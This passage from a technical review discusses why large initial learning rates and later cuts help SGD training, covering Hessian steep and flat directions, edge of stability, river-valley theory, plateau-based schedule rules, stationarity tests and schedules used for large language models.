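Directional bias arises only if SGD overshoots along steep directions during the first stage. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tested for this in a four-layer convolutional network and a 32-layer ResNet during the first six epochs of training on CIFAR-10. At each iteration, they took only the component of the SGD step along the top Hessian eigenvector, scaled it by a factor between 0.25 and 4, and recorded the average change in training loss over ten batches.

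| Length of the step | Convolutional network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or a half of the actual step | About −2% | About −0.5% |
| Twice the actual step | +2.1% | +3% |
| Four times the actual step | +11.1% | +13.1% |

Steps shorter than the actual one lowered the loss and longer ones raised it, so the actual step left the loss nearly unchanged. The parameters crossed the loss valley and ended at about the same loss on the other side.

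A quadratic model shows what this implies. Let g be the full-batch gradient along a direction with curvature h, and let v be the variance that batch sampling adds to it. A step along that direction alone changes the loss on average by

−ηg² + ½η²h(g² + v)

Without noise, a step with learning rate η along a direction of curvature h leaves the loss unchanged when ηh = 2, the stability threshold. With noise, the loss stays unchanged on average at a lower curvature. In one run by Jastrzębski and colleagues, the learning rate was 0.005 and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 160, so ηh was about 0.8 and a full-batch step would have stopped short of the minimum along that direction. For an SGD step to leave the loss unchanged on average at that curvature, noise would have to account for 60% of the mean squared gradient along the direction.

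This partly matches the theory, in that SGD overshoots at a learning rate that would be stable for GD. In the theorems, however, the overshooting comes from the high curvature of individual examples, while in the experiment it could equally come from ordinary gradient noise. Andreyev and Beneventano's Batch Sharpness is a more direct test because it measures the curvature of individual batches.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also altered the SGD steps, starting from a network trained for four epochs. When they kept only each step's component along the top eigenvector, the network moved to a flatter region but its loss rose. When they removed that component instead, the loss fell about as far as under ordinary SGD, but the network moved to a sharper region. In most of their longer experiments, lowering the learning rate only along the steepest directions sped up training and led to sharper solutions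 that generalised at least as well as those of ordinary SGD with the same base learning rate. This result is evidence against the view that sharper solutions generalise worse.

### Why a large gradient can achieve little

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* found that, in ten-class tasks, the space spanned by the top ten Hessian eigenvectors changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the space spanned by the next ten kept drifting. This suggested that learning might happen almost entirely within the top space, because to first order a step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared norm of the gradient, and nearly all of that squared norm lies there.

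A network can show this alignment without learning anything useful. On a measure that equals 1 when the gradient is an eigenvector, networks trained on correct MNIST labels scored 0.96 or 0.97, and a network trained on random labels, from which nothing can generalise, still scored 0.86.

The inference also omits the second-order term in the formula above. If ηh is 2 along the steep directions, the two terms cancel, and those directions contribute nothing to the fall in the loss, however large their gradient is. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They split each SGD update into the part within the space of the top eigenvectors (the dominant subspace) and the rest (the bulk). The training loss stopped falling when they applied only the dominant part, but continued to fall when they applied only the bulk part, which contained little of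 the gradient. They saw similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimisers, and call the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace spurious.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeated the result on a 5,000-image version of CIFAR-10. Bulk-only updates reproduced SGD's loss curve when they began after a period of ordinary SGD, but training often diverged at larger learning rates when they began at the first step. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the dominant and bulk parts of the update separately and found that the dominant part mostly affects stability, while the bulk part produces most of the progress. These results, together with the experiments in which Jastrzębski and colleagues removed the top component, suggest that movement along steep directions keeps training out of regions too sharp for the learning rate, even when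 it doesn't lower the loss.

Deng and colleagues worked out when the paradox should occur on a quadratic loss. They summed the change in loss separately over the steep and the flat directions and found the learning rate at which each sum turns positive. The table applies their condition to a made-up case. The steep direction has a curvature of 100, a gradient of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The flat direction has a curvature of 1, a gradient of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01. Each direction contributes half of the total loss of 0.01, but the steep direction accounts for 99% of the squared gradient.

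| Learning rate | Change in loss from a steep-only step | Change in loss from a flat-only step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | +0.0075 | −0.00015 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| 0.001 | −0.0009 | −0.00001 |

At a learning rate of 0.015, still below the stability threshold of 0.02, only the flat step lowers the loss. At 0.001, the steep step lowers it 90 times as much as the flat one. The finding by Song and colleagues therefore describes training at a given learning rate. Once the rate drops, steep directions can produce most of the immediate fall in the loss.

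Deng and colleagues also derive a critical learning rate for the alignment itself. On average, the steep share of the squared gradient falls when the learning rate is below this value and rises when it is above, unless the share is already so close to 1 that it can only fall. Without noise, and with a single curvature in each group, their formula reduces to 2/(h₁ + h_n), the boundary that Beugnot and colleagues found for GD. Noise can lower the critical rate considerably. In the example, it lowers the rate to about 0.0099, half the noiseless value.

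These results assume that the Hessian is constant and that the noise has the same covariance everywhere. The theorems describe a limit in which the number of steep directions grows in proportion to the total number of directions, whereas a ten-class network has about ten steep directions among thousands or millions. The explanation of the paradox also requires the loss to be well above the level at which it will settle. Near that level, the order of the two thresholds can reverse.

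### Curvature that adapts to the learning rate

Neural networks most clearly violate the assumption that the Hessian is constant. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues grow early in training, peak, and then level off or decline. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch made the peak lower and earlier. Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch GD the largest eigenvalue hovers near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability.

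On a quadratic loss, GD just above the threshold diverges. A network can recover, because the overshooting itself moves the parameters to places with less curvature. A loss with two parameters is enough to see how:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here x is the steep direction, y is the flat one, and the curvature a along x depends on y. The gradient along y is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x². While x is near zero, only the first term matters, and y moves towards lower c. If a increases in that direction, the curvature rises as training proceeds. Once ηa exceeds 2, |x| grows at every step, and the second term grows with x² until it pushes y back towards lower curvature. Then |x| shrinks and the cycle can begin again. If c falls by 1 and a rises by 10 for each unit of y, the two terms balance when |x| is about 0.45.

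Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, analyse this loss with noise added. In their model the noise keeps x² at about η/a on average, so y behaves as if it were descending

c(y) + (η/2) ln a(y)

The second term penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the learning rate. The error along the steep direction therefore creates the preference for flat regions, so the two claims at the start of this section can be parts of one mechanism. Liu and Hu assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction, and they report no experiments.

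Adaptive curvature changes the theory of directional bias in both stages. In the first stage, the error along steep directions can stop growing on its own, so a longer stage doesn't necessarily produce a stronger bias. But a network's curvature moves towards the threshold for the current learning rate, so overshooting along the top eigenvectors should occur at a much wider range of learning rates than the theorems allow.

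The second stage is less certain. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises GD's threshold from 20 to 200, so the curvature can grow again. The steepest directions at the end of training may differ from those along which the parameters overshot earlier, and the solution that training approaches can change too. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* found that the space spanned by the top eigenvectors was stable over time, but did not track it through a drop in the learning rate.

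Training doesn't always recover, either. When Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a ResNet without batch normalisation on about 2,500 images, using full-batch gradient descent, the curvature grew and then the accuracy collapsed.

### The river valley

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why language models trained with WSD show the same loss curve as the kernel simulations, in which the loss stays high during the constant phase and then drops sharply. They conjecture that the loss landscape resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. In their picture, a high learning rate makes the parameters bounce between the valley walls while moving quickly downstream, and lowering the rate stops the bouncing and lets them settle near the river.

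Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. The theory assumes that the river turns slowly and that there is a clear gap between the curvature along it and the curvature in every other direction. Under these assumptions, Wen and colleagues prove that GD reaches the river and then follows it, that SGD keeps bouncing around it while moving downstream, and that a final learning-rate decay brings SGD close to it.

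The simplest case is a loss with a straight river, such as 5x² − 0.01y, with gradient noise of variance 1 along x. The curvature along x is 10, and the loss falls without limit as y increases. The table gives the average loss after 2,000 steps from the origin, where the loss is zero.

| Schedule | Loss from bouncing | Progress along the river | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.050 | −0.020 | 0.030 |
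| 0.01 throughout | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 for 1,900 steps, then 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.019 | −0.016 |

Until the learning rate drops, the run at 0.1 looks much worse than the run at 0.01, even though it has travelled ten times as far. The last 100 steps remove the bouncing and reveal that progress.

Like the kernel theory of WSD, the river-valley account agrees with directional bias about the high-rate stage but not about the end of training. In the river-valley account, the error left at the end is mostly the remaining distance along the flat river. Measuring oscillation along steep directions at a high learning rate therefore supports both the river-valley account and directional bias, but doesn't show which kind of error is left at the end.

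Wen and colleagues' most direct evidence is the loss along the straight line between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would between opposite walls of a valley, and fell steadily between two from the decay phase. These results fit the river-valley picture, but an ordinary quadratic bowl with noisy gradients would give similar curves, so they can't establish that the river bends or that the bends matter. The kernel theory of WSD also explains the sudden drop without needing bends.

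Wen and colleagues propose that the valley arises because some words are more predictable than others. When a model assigns probability p to one of two possible next words, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the difference in their scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when one word is 99% likely. Uncertain choices therefore create steep directions, while near-certain ones, such as the word that completes a known fact, create flat ones. They show that such a valley arises in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. Training at a constant learning rate teaches the predictable words, and decaying the rate improves the probabilities of the uncertain ones.

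If decay only moves the model towards the river, training should be able to resume at the high learning rate from the decayed model, without returning to the checkpoint before the decay. In tests on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, a schedule that did this performed comparably to cosine runs tuned separately for 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and better than ordinary WSD with the same amount of compute.

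*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) tested parts of this account in training where several workers run SGD separately and periodically average their parameters. The loss stalled or diverged when each averaged update kept only its component along steep directions, whereas keeping only the component along flat directions closely matched normal training and was sometimes slightly faster.

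*AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined Muon, an optimiser that rebalances each weight matrix's update so that a few large components do not dominate it. In a small network trained on 5,000 MNIST images, Muon's updates had a much smaller component along steep directions than those of SGD or AdamW. Enlarging the flat part of the updates sped up training, while enlarging the steep part could destabilise it. Kim and colleagues then modified Muon to suppress the steep part, and the new method reached Muon's final performance on a 720-million-parameter language model in about a third fewer steps. They computed the Hessian directions only in small networks, so the language-model result is stronger evidence that the method works than that it works by suppressing the steep part.

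*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can follow a slowly turning river at learning rates up to nearly 2 divided by the largest curvature, the same threshold as for a quadratic, and that its speed is almost proportional to the learning rate. The original theorem of Wen and colleagues covered only much lower learning rates. For example, if the largest curvature is 200 times the gap between steep and flat curvature, the old limit is 1/800 of the new one.

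Momentum with parameter β raises the highest stable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for β = 0.9, but hardly changes the speed of training at a given learning rate. Lu and colleagues tested this on a language model with 20 million parameters. At a learning rate of 1, training diverged without momentum and converged with β = 0.9 or 0.95. At a learning rate of 0.1, changing β from 0.9 to 0.95 made little difference to the final loss. The highest stable learning rate rose with β as predicted, although matching the measured values required extra fitted constants.

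None of these tests compares the final test loss of two schedules at the same training loss. They measure the speed and stability of optimisation, whereas directional bias is meant to explain generalisation. Liu and Hu raise the same concern about their own model, in which a well-chosen high learning rate speeds up the later decay but may not lead to a solution that generalises well.

### Which features the network learns first

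A rival explanation is that the initial learning rate changes what the network learns from each example. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* constructs data with two kinds of pattern. The first follows a linear rule but is noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The second has almost no noise, and a network can memorise it from a few examples. No linear rule can capture this second pattern, because its inputs point in three nearly identical directions and the middle one has a different label from the outer two. A fifth of the training examples contain only the first pattern, a fifth only the second, and the rest both.

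At a low learning rate, the network quickly memorises the second pattern. It then has little left to learn from the examples that contain both, so it learns the noisy rule from only 20% of the data. At a high rate, the updates are too noisy for the network to memorise the second pattern, and it learns the rule from 80% of the data. After the rate drops, the remaining 20% is enough for it to learn the second pattern. Both networks fit the training set, but the one that started at the high rate has learned the noisy rule better.

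Li, Wei and Ma imitated this with real images by adding a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 pictures. The network with a low initial rate memorised the patch at once and was less accurate on unmodified images. The network with a high initial rate did not learn the patch until the rate dropped. They got the same benefit at a low rate by adding noise inside the network and reducing it later, which suggests that the noise matters more than the step length. Their proof also adds Gaussian noise to the gradient, in place of the noise from sampling batches.

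Feature order and directional bias both predict a jump in accuracy when the learning rate drops, but they predict different results as the training loss approaches zero. The benefit of directional bias should disappear, as it did in the kernel experiments by Beugnot and colleagues, because both schedules approach the same solution, while the benefit of feature order should remain because the networks have learned different functions. Training with both schedules to a much lower loss and checking whether the accuracy gap closes would help separate the explanations, although both effects could be present in a network.

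*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows that a high learning rate can also change which features a linear model uses. In the paper's setup, every training label is 1, and every input contains the same informative coordinate, of size √γ, plus a much longer irrelevant part that is perpendicular to the irrelevant parts of all the other inputs.

To see the effect, suppose γ = 100, the irrelevant part has a squared length of 1,000, and SGD takes one step from zero.

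| Learning rate | Prediction on the training example | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 (fits the label exactly) | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.0091 (lowest test error) | 10 | 81 | 0.09 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in both columns. The exact fit produces most of the label from the irrelevant part of the input, so it gives the informative coordinate too little weight. The higher rate gives that coordinate about the right weight but overshoots the training label tenfold. The overshoot adds little error on a new input, whose irrelevant part is almost perpendicular to the old one.

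The gap between exact fitting and the best combination of the training inputs remains wide with more examples. For γ = 100 and an irrelevant part with a squared length of 50,000, exact fitting reaches a test error of 0.25 with 500 examples, while the best combination reaches it with about 15. Ranade and Sahai prove that, wherever exact fitting fails, one pass of SGD at a high constant rate comes within a logarithmic factor of the best combination's test error. They also prove that SGD's training error can rise during the whole pass.

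The model is linear and noiseless, with idealised geometry, so it does not show how common the effect is in practice. The effect also works differently from directional bias. All the inputs have the same length, which leaves no first-stage window for the SGD theorems, and the benefit exists only while the training error is high. If training continued on the single example at a low, stable learning rate, the model would converge to the exact fit and the test error would rise from 0.09 to 0.83.

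## Lowering the learning rate when the error stops falling

People who trained image classifiers were cutting the learning rate on plateaus years before anyone connected this with steep and flat directions. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton started at 0.01 and divided the rate by 10, by hand, whenever the error on held-out validation images stopped improving. They did this three times in about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, so the last rate was a thousandth of the first.

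He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used the same heuristic to train ResNets on ImageNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which introduced these networks. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by 10 each time the error levelled off. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, however, they fixed the cuts in advance, at one half and three quarters of the 64,000 training steps. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes a third approach, with two tenfold cuts shortly before the end of training.

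### A plateau rule, step by step

Software can make the cuts automatically. PyTorch and Keras, two widely used programming libraries, each include a tool called *ReduceLROnPlateau*, which by default multiplies the rate by 0.1 and has a "patience" of 10 epochs. PyTorch's version stores the best value so far and counts the epochs that don't improve on it by a set margin. It cuts the rate when the count exceeds the patience.

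The table follows this rule with a factor of 0.1, a patience of 2 and a margin of 1%.

| Epoch | Learning rate | Validation loss | Loss needed to count as better | Epochs without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.000 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.782 | 2 |
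| 7 | 0.1 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.782 | 0 |

The loss fell in every epoch, but after epoch 4 it fell too slowly to count as an improvement. PyTorch's default margin of 0.01% makes this less likely, but noise can also trigger a cut in the learning rate while the underlying loss is still falling. Suppose that loss falls by 0.05% per epoch and one unusually low reading lands 1% below the trend. The trend needs 20 epochs to reach that reading, so a patience of 10 runs out first unless noise produces another reading that is low enough.

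### Progress that the loss hides

Wu and colleagues think people are right to wait before cutting the learning rate. They cite the ImageNet training curves in the ResNet paper, where the training error makes no visible progress between about 200,000 and 300,000 steps. At 256 images per step, that is 20 passes through the data at an apparently useless learning rate. In their explanation, SGD can't fit the steep directions at this rate, so the loss stays high, but it keeps fitting the flat ones. Luo and colleagues also recommend a long first stage and say their theorem explains why people train until the error plateaus and then cut the rate. They add that this technique, which people use for speed, also improves predictions.

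Training can make a lot of progress while the loss is on a plateau. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvatures of 1 and 0.01, each direction contributes 0.1 to the initial loss, and GD runs at a learning rate of 2, which is exactly the stability threshold. At each step, the error in the steep direction flips sign without changing size, while the error in the flat direction shrinks by 2%. The table shows what happens if training then switches to gradient flow and stops at a loss of 0.01.

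| Steps before the cut | Loss at the cut | Squared distance from the solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.110 | 1.9 |
| 114 | 0.101 | 0.21 |
| 171 | 0.1001 | 0.039 |

The loss falls by less than 1% between steps 114 and 171, but waiting those 57 steps before lowering the learning rate brings the final parameters more than five times closer in squared distance. The smallest possible squared distance at this loss is 0.02.

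### Growth instead of a plateau

The loss plateaus in this example only because the learning rate is exactly at the threshold. The same is true of Nakkiran's three-sample example, where the loss drops to 2/3 and stays there. The SGD theorems use a rate above the threshold for the steepest training example, so the error along the steep direction grows throughout the first stage and the loss must eventually rise. In the two-point example from Wu and colleagues, the loss rises from 0.9 to 1.07 in the first epoch.

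A rate just above the threshold could make the growth too slow to notice. But if the steepest example supplied all the loss, keeping that loss within 5% over 20 epochs would require a rate no more than 0.06% above the threshold. The ImageNet curves cannot rule this out directly, because they show the share of misclassified images, which can stay level while the loss changes. However, Kaiming He and colleagues did not tune the rate that precisely, and started at a round 0.1.

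Label noise gives a more robust plateau. At a stable rate, SGD adds noise along steep directions as fast as it removes it, so the loss levels off while the flat directions continue to improve. The ResNet training on ImageNet had a lasting source of noise even without wrong labels. He and colleagues randomly resized, cropped, flipped and recoloured the images, so the network rarely received exactly the same input twice. Curvature that adapts to the learning rate can also hold the oscillation steady, as in networks at the edge of stability. In both cases, progress can continue without showing in the loss, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But the theorems don't cover either case, and in the kernel model with label noise, the best schedule leaves most of the final error along flat directions.

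The number of cuts is also more consistent with noise than with overshooting. In the theorems, one cut makes every example stable, and any further cut only slows training. That cut needn't be tenfold, since reducing the rate by slightly more than half can be enough. With persistent noise, each cut lowers the level at which the error settles, which gives a reason to make three cuts, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did.

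The theorems show the benefit of a long high-rate stage followed by a lower rate and early stopping, for noiseless linear and kernel regression with nearly unrelated examples. The length of the high-rate stage depends on how closely the residual should align with the top eigenvector, not on the loss curve, so the theorems support cutting the rate at a plateau only by analogy. Wu and colleagues are fairly careful about this, writing that their requirement "coincidentally agrees" with practice, while Luo and colleagues present their result more directly as an explanation.

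### Scaling the learning rate with the batch size

Wu and colleagues take the linear scaling rule from Goyal and colleagues (2017). The rule raises the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, so the ResNet learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 256 images becomes 3.2 for batches of 8,192.

When the inputs are perpendicular, doubling both the learning rate η and the batch size b leaves the parameters at the end of each epoch exactly unchanged. This holds because every example appears once per epoch, and a step's effect on each example in the batch depends on η and b only through their ratio. The kernel theorem by Luo and colleagues uses one example per step and does not include a comparable result.

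The linear-regression theorem lets the learning rate keep scaling with batch size, even for large batches. When the whole training set is one batch, the window for the first-stage learning rate starts at about n/d₁. The explanation by Wu and colleagues therefore implies that GD should use the same rate they reject as impractical.

The linear scaling rule fails when examples overlap. Suppose each input has squared length 1, with half of it along a direction that all the inputs share and half along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. For the usual loss with the factor ½, the largest curvature of a batch's loss is 0.5 + 0.5/b, where b is the batch size. The learning-rate threshold is 2 for a single example, 3.6 for a batch of 8 and just under 4 for a batch of 256, where linear scaling from a single example would give 512. The FashionMNIST network trained by Wu and colleagues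 behaved more like this, since an 80-fold larger batch only doubled the learning rate at which training stopped converging.

The same rule follows from gradient noise, even when the inputs are not perpendicular. Li, Chen and colleagues show in their kernel model that when time is measured by the sum of the learning rates, the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling both leaves the noise the same and halves the number of steps, as long as the higher rate is stable. The noise explanation also predicts where the rule should fail, which makes it the better explanation for data with overlapping examples.

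### Testing whether SGD has settled

A plateau means the loss has stopped falling at the current learning rate, or is falling too slowly to see. We can't tell from a plateau whether SGD is still making progress along the flat directions or why it keeps oscillating along the steep ones. Several researchers have therefore tried to test for stationarity, the state in which SGD only fluctuates around a solution.

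Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from a standard bound for SGD at a constant, sufficiently small rate:

E‖r‖² after t steps ≤ (1 − ηh_n)^t × ‖r‖² at the start + 2ησ²/h_n

Here h_n is the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise at the solution. The first term is the starting error that SGD has yet to remove, and the second is the noise. Pesme and colleagues prove that cutting the rate whenever the two terms become equal makes the squared distance fall in proportion to 1/t, the best possible rate for this class of problems. (The proof covers convex losses that curve by at least h_n in every direction.)

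Using this rule directly requires knowing the curvature, the noise and the distance to the solution, but it still shows how long to wait. With η = 0.1, h_n = 0.1, σ² = 0.01 and a starting distance of 1, the terms become equal after about 390 steps. After a tenfold cut, the next stage takes about 3,000 steps, because progress along the flattest direction is ten times slower. If a plateau rule keeps its patience fixed, a patience that works at the first rate can therefore be much too short after two cuts.

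The oldest practical test for when to cut the learning rate, introduced by Georg Pflug in 1983, averages the inner products of successive stochastic gradients. While SGD is moving towards the solution, successive gradients tend to agree in direction, so the average is positive. Once SGD has settled, the average has a slightly negative expected value, so the learning rate is cut when the average turns negative.

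Pesme and colleagues prove that this test fails even on a quadratic loss. The average's expected value is proportional to the learning rate η, but its random error after t steps shrinks only as 1/√t, whatever the learning rate. Detecting the sign therefore takes about 1/η² steps, while SGD settles in about 1/η. Ignoring constants, at a learning rate of 0.001 that is a million steps, compared with a thousand. For a long time after a cut, the sign of the average is nearly random. In a least-squares simulation with a million steps, the test triggered so many cuts that the learning rate ended near zero.

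### Measuring distance instead of loss

One test for when to cut the learning rate measures how far the parameters have moved since the last cut. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the square of this distance first rises with a slope between 1 and 2, then flattens as SGD settles. The test compares the squared distance at two step counts, one 1.5 times the other, and cuts the rate when the slope between them is below a threshold such as 0.6. If the squared distance grows from 4 to 7 between steps 100 and 150, the slope is log(1.75)/log(1.5), or 1.38, and the rate stays the same. If it grows from 30 to 33 between steps 1,000 and 1,500, the slope is 0.24 and the rate drops.

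Distance helps detect hidden progress because, unlike the loss, it doesn't weight each direction by its curvature. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the loss falls by 8% between steps 57 and 114, while the squared distance from the start grows by 60%. With checks at steps 76, 114 and 171, the slope is 0.68 and then 0.46, so the rule cuts the learning rate at step 171. The rule would not work in the first stage of the SGD theorems, though, because the steep error grows exponentially there, so the slope keeps rising and never triggers a cut.

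Pesme and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and their results are the most direct evidence that waiting to cut the learning rate after progress stalls can improve the final accuracy. The test accuracy flattened at around epoch 50. Cutting the rate tenfold at that point gave a lower final accuracy than the hand-tuned schedule, which cut it at epochs 150 and 250. The weights' distance from their starting point kept rising noticeably until about epoch 150. When they gave this distance to PyTorch's plateau rule instead of the loss, the rule cut the rate at around epoch 140, and the final accuracy matched that of the best schedules.

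The experiment is stronger evidence for the advice than for any explanation of why it works. It doesn't measure the direction of the remaining error, and a network whose weights keep moving at a high learning rate might be reaching a flatter region or learning different features. Pesme and colleagues also had to choose a patience and a margin for the rule, and they leave open whether those values work for other networks.

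### Later tests

*Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization* (2019) introduced SASA, a method that holds the learning rate η constant until a hypothesis test detects stationarity. The test is based on the quantity w·g − ½η‖g‖², which Sho Yaida had used in 2018, where w is the parameter vector and g is the gradient. Each SGD step changes the squared length of w by −2η(w·g) + η²‖g‖², which is −2η times this quantity. If SGD is stationary, the average change must be zero, so the quantity must also average to zero, as *Principles of Statistical Inference in Online Problems* (2022) states.

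When the data are inconclusive, a test's default assumption determines whether it cuts the rate. SASA assumes that SGD is still making progress until the data show otherwise, and Pesme and colleagues suspect that this makes it cut too rarely. *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2020) introduces a successor, SASA+, which reverses the assumption and cuts the rate by a default factor of ten whenever it can't rule out stationarity. With noisy measurements, SASA+ may therefore cut too early. The same paper proposes a simpler test that fits a straight line to recent training losses and cuts the rate unless the line clearly slopes down. This handles noise better than counting epochs, but because it uses only the loss, it misses the same progress along flat directions.

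Papers on other automatic methods report good results on small image tasks. *Understanding and Detecting Convergence for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2020) found that its method for detecting convergence gave higher test accuracy than a steadily decreasing rate and was less sensitive to the starting conditions. *AutoDrop* (2021) reports a CIFAR-10 error of 3.73% for a wide ResNet, lower than with the hand-set schedules it tested. These comparisons show that a program can time the cuts as well as a person, at least on familiar benchmarks.

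*Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proposes another test, and *AutoSGD* (2025) can raise the rate as well as lower it. *A Unified and Computationally Efficient Non-Gaussian Statistical Modeling Framework* (2026) describes a method that starts several runs from different points. It checks whether the runs agree, whether each has stopped drifting, and whether a gradient test based partly on the work of Pesme and colleagues detects any persistent movement. Using several runs is practical for a statistical model but takes too much computation for a large network.

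To check a single network with less compute, one can save a copy of the model on the plateau, train the copy briefly at a low rate, and repeat this from a later point. If the later copy reaches a lower loss, training at the high rate was still making progress. In the quadratic example, the copies from steps 57, 114 and 171 would quickly fall to losses of about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, while the main run's loss stays near 0.1.

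### What large-scale training uses now

Developers usually set the learning-rate schedule for a large language model in advance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) name cosine decay and WSD as the most prominent schedules. Cosine decay lowers the rate along a smooth curve over the whole run, while WSD keeps it constant for up to about 80% of training. Li, Chen and colleagues say that two large Chinese language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were trained with WSD.

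In these comparisons, WSD does at most slightly better than cosine decay. Li, Wang and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which it matched cosine decay and in some cases did better. WSD is also more practical because developers can extend the constant phase without choosing the total number of steps at the start.

Researchers disagree more about the shape of the decay. Defazio and colleagues (2023) and Bergsma and colleagues (2025) recommend a straight line. Hägele and colleagues (2024) got better results from 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the decay completed. A 2025 numerical study by Luo and colleagues (a different group from the one that proved the kernel theorems) arrived at roughly (1 − x)^1.5. Halfway through the decay, these shapes leave the learning rate at 50%, 29% and 35% of its peak. In the kernel theory, many shapes achieve the same convergence rate, so such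 differences may often matter little.

None of the large-scale schedules that Li, Wang and colleagues name reacts to the loss. Their survey is brief, so it doesn't prove that large training runs no longer use plateau-triggered cuts, but there is a good reason to avoid them. When the length of a run is fixed, the best time to start lowering the rate depends on how many steps remain, which can't be inferred from the current loss. On the hard kernel task, the loss levels off hundreds of thousands of steps before the decay should begin.

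PyTorch and Keras still include plateau rules. According to their documentation, models often benefit from reducing the learning rate by a factor of 2 to 10 once learning stagnates. These rules make most sense in smaller projects that go through the same data many times and have no fixed end date, which is how Krizhevsky and colleagues were working in 2012.
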